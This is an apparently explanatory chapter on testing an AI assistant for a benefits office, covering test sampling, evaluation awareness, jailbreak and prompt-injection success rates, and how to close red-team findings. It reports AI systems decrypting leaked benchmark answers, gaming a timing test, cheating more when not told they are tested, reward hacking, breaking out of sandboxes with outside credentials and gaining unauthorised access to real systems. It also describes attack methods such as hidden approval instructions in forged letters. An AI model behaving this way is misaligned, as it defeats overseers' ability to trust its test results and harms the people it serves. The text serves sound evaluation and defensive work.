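An office that has never run an assistant has no past conversations to test it with, but its letters, emails and notes of telephone calls at least show what people ask about. People write to a chatbot differently from how they speak to a caseworker, however. Many teams start with less material than this. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners test products built on language models, 12 participants described informal first checks, such as "hammering" the system to see what breaks. Such checks are a sensible way to find early faults, but they cannot produce a failure rate.

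Public conversations are another substitute. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to older versions of ChatGPT. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one that would misbehave more, against 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations up to three years old, but they came from ChatGPT users and were used to predict the behaviour of ChatGPT. They would probably be less useful for predicting how a system behaves with housing claimants.

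Teams can also have a language model write the cases. These *synthetic* cases are easy to produce and useful for situations missing from the records, but they mislead in several ways. A model asked for an enquiry about rent arrears tends to write a tidy paragraph with every relevant fact, where a real claimant might write "they stopped it again why". The proportions are also invented, and the results can't be reweighted to match real use because nobody knows how often each kind of synthetic enquiry would occur. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that the model being tested may recognise written or synthetic prompts as a test.

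The office could use synthetic cases to look for faults and to decide whether a supervised pilot is safe. It should replace them with enquiries from the pilot before it estimates any rate.

### A good sample of the wrong thing

A test with a perfect sample can still predict nothing useful if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose the office tested the assistant on every enquiry from last year. If the score would then be right, the smaller test had a poor sample, and more cases or better weights will fix it. If the score would still be wrong, the problem is what the test measures. This happens when an office marks replies by how closely they match its official leaflet, because a reply can repeat the leaflet faithfully and still not tell the claimant which form to send.

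Such measures are common. *Results-Actionability Gap* reports that 13 participants used automatic tests on whole products, including scores that count the words a reply shares with a reference answer. They described these measures as often "bordering on useless". The review of 445 benchmarks addressed the same problem and found widespread gaps in construct validity.

A test can also stop measuring what it once did. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information on the web, but its answers have since leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where models can find them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. This takes considerable skill, but a buyer who wants a research assistant would be wrong to count those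 answers as successful research.

Loose scoring rules have a similar effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a programming task with known flaws in which Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, had to make a piece of code run faster. The test timed only one function, and the model moved an unusual amount of the work outside that function and tuned its solution to the test data. A faster time on that test does not mean a customer's program would run faster.

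### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. If the model then behaves differently, even a test set of real enquiries in the right proportions will give the wrong rate.

Most tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests, but also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Many tests were recognisable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

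A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. They found such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of the records from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and in 0.018% of real conversations. In the simulated conversations, the rate of these remarks and the rate of "test" labels were both within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real use. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues that reveal a test, at least in chat.

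Clues that a model is being tested matter more as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a setting that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

In Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, 43% of the Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, the highest recent figure from Anthropic. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critical post by cheema (2026), reports these figures from the system card. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 together with Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards (*Claude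 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

To produce the score, an investigator examines each transcript with tools that read the model's internal calculations, and a judge model rates the findings. A score of 1 means no sign that the model was aware of being tested, 2 to 5 means the signs are weak or unconnected to anything the model did, and 6 or more requires a link between the awareness and a concrete choice. The judge believed that recognising the test influenced the model's behaviour in 43% of transcripts, so the model may have recognised the test in more than that.

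This is a different measure from the one in Fortune (2025), which reported that an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, voiced suspicion in about 13% of transcripts. It therefore does not follow from the two figures that awareness has tripled.

### How much awareness changes behaviour

The 43% doesn't show whether the model's suspicion made it behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives almost no estimate of either. The complaint is fair. A judge can find a suspicion and a choice in the same transcript, but learning what the model would have done without the suspicion requires running the task again with the clues removed or changed.

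Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The article also covers more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak *sandbox*, a closed computing environment, where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because Opus 5.5 broke out in only 3.3% of scenarios, although its awareness score in the audit was almost the same as that of Mythos 5.1. However, the awareness scores and breakout rates come from different scenarios, so the comparison can't settle the question.

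peralice tried the direct experiment on a small scale. In a task that tempted the model to take a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. With one added line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, having picked the wording that seemed most likely to reveal a difference. It shows that awareness can greatly change this model's behaviour in at least one task. It does not give a correction that a buyer could apply to other tests.

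OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour on a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether a programming agent heeds warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised Codex records. It also reports that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

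The explanation seems to be how the models interpreted the test's aim. In runs where a model's reasoning correctly identified the aim as heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. In runs where the reasoning instead treated the warning as a planted instruction that the model was being tested on resisting, the success rate was 22.8%. Those runs might have differed in other ways, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompt. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Stating the right aim raised its success rate substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered it.

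This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned agent behaviour and so hinted at the aim. The gap between test and use in OpenAI's study could also have arisen because the test cases only approximately matched real ones, and tests designed to provoke failures tend to be harder than ordinary work.

A buyer therefore can't assume that a model will look safer in testing than it is, and subtracting a few points for test awareness would be a guess. Comparisons between models are more reliable. OpenAI reports that models that did better on the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use. This helps an office choose between two assistants, but a test error of 10 to 37 points can still make either one wrongly pass or fail an acceptance criterion.

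The most useful precaution is to measure how recognisable the test is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so on prompts from real use. For Beam the rates were similar, except in tests where users tried to persuade it to abandon its rules, when the model sometimes remarked on the attempt. If the vendor does not let the office read the assistant's reasoning, the office can mix transcripts from the acceptance test and the pilot and have another model sort them by source. If the sorting is much better than chance, the office should find out which features make the test recognisable, such as the spelling, the invented names or a database that never fails, and change them before relying on the score.

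## What adversarial test sets measure

Suppose the benefits office forges 200 landlords' letters, each with a hidden instruction to approve the claim, and the assistant obeys 30 of them. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which a system does what the attacker wants, is 15%. The office can't conclude that 15% of next year's letters will produce a false approval, because almost all the letters it receives are genuine. Among forged letters the rate could be well above 15%, since a fraudster who finds one that works will send it again. Reweighting worked for the Somali questions because the office knew their share of all enquiries, but it won't work here because nobody knows how many forged letters will arrive next year or how skilled the forgers will be.

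The rate also depends on how hard the testers looked for cases that make the system fail. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), a critique of how researchers report failures in language software, points out that if a model makes any errors, somebody can build a test set on which it scores zero. An assistant that answers 99.9% of enquiries correctly would score 0% on a collection of its own mistakes.

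### From named abilities to live attackers

The mildest adversarial tests check one named ability at a time. In CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, testers list abilities such as handling negation and write many short cases for each, often from templates. Some cases have a known answer. Others come in pairs that test how a change to the input affects the result. For example, changing a person's name should leave the result the same, and adding a complaint to a review should not make a program rate it as happier. The office could still use such a test, for example by swapping a Somali name for an English one in the same enquiry. A failure identifies what is broken, but the failure rate on templated cases doesn't measure how often the system would fail for actual claimants.

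In a second method, people write cases against a particular model and keep the ones it gets wrong. The best-known early example is *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers collected cases in three rounds. After each round they set aside a new test set and trained a stronger model for the next writers to work against. Dynabench, a website that opened in 2020, extended the approach to other tasks, including hate speech detection. Testers still use this method, though the models of that period are long obsolete.

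A fixed attack collection is a stored set of attacks used to test every system. Scale AI's *Fortress* has more than 1,010 prompts that experts wrote to draw out help with weapons, political violence or crime. Each has a harmless counterpart, because otherwise a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. A fixed collection is easy to rerun and allows direct comparison between systems, but it becomes less useful over time. Half of the Fortress prompts are public, and a system trained on an attack can block it without being any better at resisting new ones.

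In adaptive testing, the tester uses each reply to revise the next attempt. This kind of test most closely resembles a real attack and is the hardest to repeat, because the result depends on who was attacking and for how long.

### Cases that favour one system

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued that adversarial sets should not be used as benchmarks because they guarantee poor scores for current models while obscuring the abilities that a benchmark should measure.

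Building a test set from one model's mistakes can severely distort comparisons with other models. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated. If testers collect 500 questions that A gets wrong, A scores 0% on this set and B scores about 90%, although the two are equally accurate overall. If the testers had collected B's mistakes instead, the ranking would have been reversed. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reached the conclusion in its title.

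Wrong labels accumulate in adversarial test sets, as they can in slices chosen for their errors. If a model is wrong on 5% of questions and the answer key is wrong on another 3%, more than a third of the model's apparent failures are mistakes in the key.

*Adversarial NLI* had already partly defended adversarial tests by arguing that people can keep renewing them so that they stay difficult as models improve. Models soon reach the top of a fixed benchmark, and its score then stops distinguishing them. Renewing the test addresses saturation but doesn't make the test fair, because each new round still targets a particular model. Collecting attacks against many systems at once would reduce this bias.

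For an acceptance test of one system, I think the objection mostly loses its force.

If an assistant leaks an address, that is a failure whether or not the same trick would have worked on a competitor's product. The objection matters again when the office chooses between vendors. If testers spend six months attacking one assistant and then try the attacks they collected on both, the first will look worse than it deserves.

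### AILuminate with and without attacks

A *jailbreak* is a user's message written to get around a system's safety rules. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) measured how much known jailbreaks change a safety score. They sent each system 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as privacy and violent crime, first as written and then rewritten with each of several attack tactics. A single grader model marked every reply as violating the safety rules or not.

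Across 39 text systems, 79.9% of replies to plain prompts were acceptable, compared with 60.1% of replies to attacks. On a five-grade scale, 35 of the systems got a lower grade under attack, six of them by two grades. No system got higher than the middle grade, Good, for resisting attacks. All the systems had openly available weights, and the results are anonymous, so a buyer can't look up a product.

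The plain prompts already invite hazardous replies, so the 79.9% is not a rate for ordinary use either. Good means that a system's share of unsafe replies was between half and one and a half times that of a reference system, not that it met a fixed limit. If the reference system gave unsafe replies to 20% of prompts, one that did so for 29% would be rated Good.

Goel and colleagues treat the gap between the two scores as the main result and suggest that organisations set a maximum gap before release. A limit on the gap alone would be a mistake, because a system that is already unsafe before the attacks can have a small gap. Sexual content had the smallest fall of the 12 categories, at 6.4 percentage points, but it also had the lowest score both before the attacks (59.3%) and after them (52.9%).

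The grader's errors also make the gap hard to interpret. On a set of attacked prompts with known answers, it missed 17.1% of the violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the acceptable replies. The grader flagged 39.9% of attacked replies in the benchmark, which the earlier correction formula turns into a true rate of about 19%. For the plain prompts, the formula gives an impossible negative rate, because the grader flagged only 20.1% of replies. At a false-alarm rate of 29.7%, it would have flagged more than that even if every reply were acceptable. Either the grader makes fewer false alarms on plain prompts, in which case part of the 20-point gap comes from the grader, or the replies used to check it were unusually difficult. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this accuracy would be too low for a full release, and MLCommons, the industry group that runs the benchmark, labels the benchmark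 a draft.

### Separate indicators for agents

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent reads, as in the office's forged letters. The security company Gray Swan includes it among the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Gray Swan publishes each result separately and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

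The prompt-injection results span almost the whole possible range. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch reporting, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones.

Other indicators use different units. The figures for chemical and biological misuse are the chance of a break in one attempt. They were 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. *Reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, involves no attacker. The figure for it was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. An average of these numbers would have no clear meaning, and a buyer whose agent reads strangers' letters needs the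 prompt-injection figure in particular.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to companies it ranks. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan (2026) states in its launch announcement that it pays for the public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection even though Nvidia helped to build 12 of the benchmarks, which is mildly reassuring.

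The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two public bodies that evaluate advanced models, helped design a Gray Swan competition on indirect prompt injection, and some of their staff co-authored the paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). The competition was a joint exercise with AI developers, not an independent government evaluation. Attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and that every model failed at least once.

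When testers put in that much effort, whether a system fails at least once no longer separates strong systems from weak ones. On the results page of another challenge, which Gray Swan ran with the UK institute, the top five testers are tied at 924 breaks each, probably because they ran out of targets, and are ranked by speed.

### Attack success and the number of attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

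1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100, which a script might send in a few minutes. A system with a reported "1% attack success" could therefore resist a casual attacker but still fail against a persistent one.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates against that model on a Gray Swan benchmark for three different numbers of attempts. The last column shows the rates the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

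| Attempts | Independent 1% chance | Claude Opus 4.5, measured | Claude Opus 4.5, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises much more slowly than the formula predicts. This would happen if some targets were easy to break and others nearly impossible. Suppose half of a system's targets break in 2% of attempts and the other half never do. The average is still 1% per attempt, but at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds only 43% of the time. Since the pattern differs between systems, an office should measure success over the number of attempts it cares about instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

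Models have become harder to hijack since then. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15, from a benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Comparing these figures with the Opus 4.5 row for 10 attempts would measure progress only if the attacks were the same.

Conversations also give an attacker several attempts. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They used both single messages and conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 3.6% with single messages to 16.2% in conversations, and against GPT-5.4 from 2.7% to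 24.7%. GPT-5.4 therefore looked safer than Opus 4.6 on single messages but less safe in conversations.

Much of the increase may come from giving the attacker more attempts. The conversations averaged 4.8 attacking messages. For that many independent attempts, the formula gives 16% for Opus 4.6, which matches the measured rate, but only 12% for GPT-5.4, about half of what Cisco found. Adapting to the model's replies seems to have helped more against GPT-5.4, although the two tests also used different messages. Conversations do not always produce a higher rate. For Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%.

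Effort can also be measured in money. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a search for *universal jailbreaks*, which FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the search had cost more than $14,200 without finding one.

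These prices are easy to understand, but they apply to one search method that combined publicly documented techniques. Somebody with a better method could pay less, and FAR.AI calls its standard a floor. BIML (2026), a research institute for machine-learning security, is harsher about all such tests, and its co-author Gary McGraw compares them with a "badness-ometer" whose best reading is "who knows?". He is right about security in general, since no test covers attacks that nobody has invented. But a test can still put an upper limit on the success of a specified attacker with a specified budget, and an office can use that limit.

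### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An office may test an AI system on a thousand queries and then receive a million in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that the smaller test would miss. Their method relies on differences in risk between queries that the model refuses in testing. One such query might get a harmful reply once in a thousand tries and another once in a billion. They call the chance of a harmful reply the query's *elicitation probability*. Testers can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same query, or use the model's internal probabilities to calculate how likely it is to write one particular harmful sentence.

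The researchers then look only at the riskiest queries. The highest probability rises fairly regularly as the number of queries grows. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the size of the exponent by 0.75, from 4 to 3. If the pattern continues, the size of the exponent falls to 2.25 for 10,000 queries and to about 1.69 for 100,000, giving probabilities of 0.56% and 2.1%.

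They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study record floods, explains why the points often fall near a line.

The method was tested on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was about fiftyfold. Some forecasts must therefore have been much further off, though mostly for probabilities so small that the forecast and the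 true value differed by less than two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 queries, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

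One unusual query can skew a forecast because the line is fitted to only ten points, and a small sample may not contain the kind of query that causes the worst failures. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. They did not study changes in what users ask or attackers who learn from each refusal, both of which are normal after a release. Most of their results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, but a harmful reply can take many forms. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, their predictions of whether any query's probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

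The amount of grading is another obstacle for an office. Sampling a hundred replies to each of 1,000 queries produces 100,000 replies to grade, and a hundred samples will usually miss a kind of reply whose probability is well below 1%. Using the model's internal probabilities is quicker but requires access that a vendor may not give. The method suits developers better, but even for them a low forecast would be weak grounds for skipping an adaptive test.

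### What the criterion has to name

"Attack success below 2%" is too vague to be an acceptance criterion. It should first specify the attacker. FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in 1,000 attacks, while its expert-guided search found 385 in 500. An office concerned about opportunistic claimants needs different testers from one concerned about organised fraud.

The criterion should also specify the configuration under test and the attacker's access. In the Cisco results, turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the attack success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. The Space Lab reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards, and in none of 129 scenarios with them. The office should state whether testers can upload files, open many accounts or see why an attempt failed.

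The harm needs a definition that a grader can apply, such as "the assistant recommends approval of a false claim". An industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, has drafted a scale for rating the seriousness of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in Tom's Hardware, the scale gives each jailbreak zero to three points for how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The group advises against relying on the draft yet. The first two criteria are also useful to a benefits office, because a trick that alters one reply matters less than one that gives access to every file.

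The remaining two items, the effort and the permitted success rate, should be set together. Suppose the office wants no more than a 5% chance that a skilled tester with a claimant's account obtains a false approval within 100 attempts. If attempts were independent, each could succeed at most 0.05% of the time, and showing this would take about 5,840 attempts without a success. The office can avoid assuming independence between attempts by treating each campaign of 100 attempts as one case. The zero-failure rule then requires 59 campaigns without a success, by testers who work separately and represent the attacker the office has named.

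Running 59 automated campaigns is cheap, but few offices could pay people to run that many. Three or four human campaigns are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are still worth the money for the failures they uncover.

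## When a red-team finding counts as resolved

A red-team finding is resolved only if the developers have fixed it and somebody has retested the fix, or if a named person has formally accepted the risk. Suppose one of the office's human testers writes to the housing assistant as a landlord who wants to return a deposit, and the assistant tells him where his former tenant now lives. The developers later say they have dealt with it, which might mean that the assistant can no longer read the tenant's file, or only that it now refuses messages containing the word "deposit".

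The office has to spell this out because the industry uses the term "red-teaming" loosely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed recent exercises at AI companies and the research literature. They found unsettled questions about what the term means and what role red-teaming could play in regulation, and argued that treating it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They also wrote a set of questions to guide later exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticised the field for focusing narrowly on technical faults in models and neglecting decades of practice in cybersecurity. That practice includes tracking each fault until somebody closes it.

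### From one conversation to a class of failure

The developers should start by reproducing the failure. To do that, they need the tester's exact messages, the model version, its settings, and the tools and files it could use. They also need to run the conversation more than once. If the assistant gives out the address in 30% of runs, a developer who tries once has a 70% chance of missing the failure, and one who tries ten times has about a 3% chance.

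A single run can also make a system look better than it is. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real. When the researchers reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

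The next step is to rate the finding's severity (the harm that one occurrence does) and its reach (the number of people, requests or attackers it could involve). A leaked address may affect only one tenant, but it's severe if the person posing as the landlord is a violent former partner. Universal jailbreaks have a wider reach than those that CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, calls nonuniversal, which work for only one or a few prompts.

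Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists four factors that determine how the company responds to a jailbreak and how fast. The first is whether the jailbreak is widely known, and the second is how general it is and how well the model still performs under it. The other two are the resources a response would take and its effect on legitimate users. The office should rate the danger before anybody discusses these last two, because otherwise a finding can seem less serious when the repair would take many resources or disrupt legitimate users.

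An office should consider its minor findings together before closing any of them, because an early rating can be wrong. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws but at first thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. The testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

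If the assistant is already in use, its records may show whether the failure has happened to real people, but a search of them can easily miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

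The tester reported one conversation, but the developers have to repair the class of failure it belongs to. The assistant might accept any claim to be a landlord, or any plausible reason for asking. It might also be able to open a tenant's file during a conversation with someone else. Each cause would need a different repair and retest.

Developers often can't trace a failure to one cause. Anthropic found no single root cause for its models' *biased reasoning*, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing a task. The office can still define the class of failure by behaviour, for example as "the assistant discloses a claimant's personal details to someone who has not proved a right to them". The definition is good enough if two caseworkers would agree on whether a new case fits.

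### Why blocking the reported prompt is not a fix

The quickest response is to add a filter that blocks the reported message. The tester's conversation will then pass every time, but the assistant can still open the file and may still accept the next plausible story. An attacker may get past the filter by posing as a solicitor, writing in Somali or spreading the request over four messages. The filter may also block a claimant who asks how to get her own deposit back. The office also loses its only test of the problem, because the test now passes whether or not the problem remains.

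A block is still useful for the hours or days it takes to build a repair, especially if the attack is already circulating. The finding should stay open in the meantime.

Developers can make lasting repairs in several parts of a product. In 2025, for example, the UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, change how it enforced its policies, or further train its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. OpenAI also corrected settings that had let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation.

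The best fix for the landlord's request is conventional software that lets the assistant open only the logged-in user's file. The model may still be as easy to fool, but it can't reveal an address it can't access. Kumari makes a similar point about agents in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Telling an agent not to use an outside service is not enough if it has working credentials and a route to that service.

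Access rules cannot settle every case. For example, when a support worker writes on a claimant's behalf, a person or a system has to judge whether the authorisation is genuine. If the assistant makes that judgement, the developers may have to change its training, its instructions or a classifier. These repairs need the most thorough retest, because nobody can tell from the code which cases they cover.

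Anthropic observes that many universal jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing the weaknesses behind known jailbreaks may also stop some that nobody has found. Developers can find out whether it has only by testing the system with new attacks.

### Designing the retest

A good retest combines four kinds of cases.

| Cases | Who supplies them | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
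| The original conversation, repeated | The tester, from the record | The repair does not work even on the reported case |
| Fresh variants | Someone outside the development team | The repair does not cover the whole class |
| A new attempt | The tester who found the failure | An attacker who adapts can get round the repair |
| Harmless near-neighbours | Caseworkers | The repair turns away people with legitimate requests |

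How many times to rerun the original conversation depends on how often it failed before. If it failed in 30% of runs, an unrepaired assistant has a 4% chance of passing nine in a row. Nine passes are good evidence that something has changed, but showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, as it does for a slice.

The person who writes the fresh variants should work from the definition of the class and not discuss them with the developers. The variants should differ in the sender's identity, the pretext, the language and the number of messages, because sixty rewordings of the landlord's story would test little beyond that story. Anthropic built variants of this kind after its incidents. One task could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and others only by probing or breaking out of the sandbox. A variant is no longer fresh once developers have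 used it to improve a repair, so each round needs new ones.

The tester should have at least as much time for the new attempt as before and should know what the developers changed, because a persistent attacker could work much of that out. OpenAI gave the UK institute far more help than this: prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

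The attacks never stopped working altogether. OpenAI reports that, towards the end, finding a universal attack that evaded the full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI expects that those flags would eventually get a real attacker banned, but the exercise did not test this directly because the company had switched off account bans for the testers. The result still shows that a retest can measure how much harder and more conspicuous a successful attack has become, even when some attacks still succeed.

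Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) favours realistic attacks on whole systems over benchmarks of the model alone. The company also used repeated "break-fix" cycles for its small Phi-3 language models, in which red-teamers attacked a version, developers retrained it to correct the faults, and red-teamers attacked the result. Repetition is sensible because a repair can introduce new faults. But a team that repeatedly attacks the same product may keep overlooking the same things, so later rounds should include some new testers.

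The harmless near-neighbours are used to test for *over-refusal*, the rejection of requests that the system should have answered. Safety repairs often cause this, because the easiest way to stop leaking addresses is to refuse every message about an address. Caseworkers could write 100 legitimate requests that resemble the attack, such as a claimant asking which address the office has on file for her, or a landlord asking how to report that a tenant has moved out. The office should run these requests on the versions from before and after the repair.

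Suppose the old version handled 96 of the 100 correctly and the new one handles 78. If claimants and landlords make 3,000 such requests a year, the repair will cause about 540 more to fail. The office may still prefer those failures to a leaked address, but it should first look for a narrower repair, such as asking the claimant to log in.

Safeguards that obstruct legitimate work also create pressure for exceptions. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use its models without the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, and one life sciences company can have up to 10,000 such exemptions. These exemptions reduce over-refusal, but an attacker could exploit them by posing as a trusted customer or stealing a customer's credentials. Anthropic considers this unlikely but not implausible.

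Finally, the fix has to be running everywhere people use the product. Anthropic regularly sends identical prompts through its own service and two cloud providers to check that its classifiers block the same content on each. Before deploying a significant change to those classifiers, it generally runs a dedicated *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find.

### Closing the finding or accepting the risk

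After a successful retest, the office adds the original conversation, the variants and the near-neighbours to the regression set and reruns them whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. A perfect score on this set shows only that old faults have not returned.

Some findings aren't worth repairing before release. Suppose the assistant sometimes tells a stranger which district office handles a claim. The head of housing support might accept this for six months while the developers rebuild the enquiry form. The record should include a description of the failure, its rating, the reason for accepting it, any temporary precautions, an owner and an expiry date.

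The owner needs the authority to withdraw the assistant and should be responsible for the people it could harm, which normally rules out the vendor's project manager. When the acceptance expires, the finding reopens unless the owner renews the acceptance based on current evidence. The finding should also reopen early if the risk changes, for example because the assistant gains access to more files.

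Nobody should be able to accept the leaked address in this way, because the office has made disclosing another claimant's file a blocking criterion. The office can repair the fault or remove the assistant's access to files.

### How quickly developers fix serious findings

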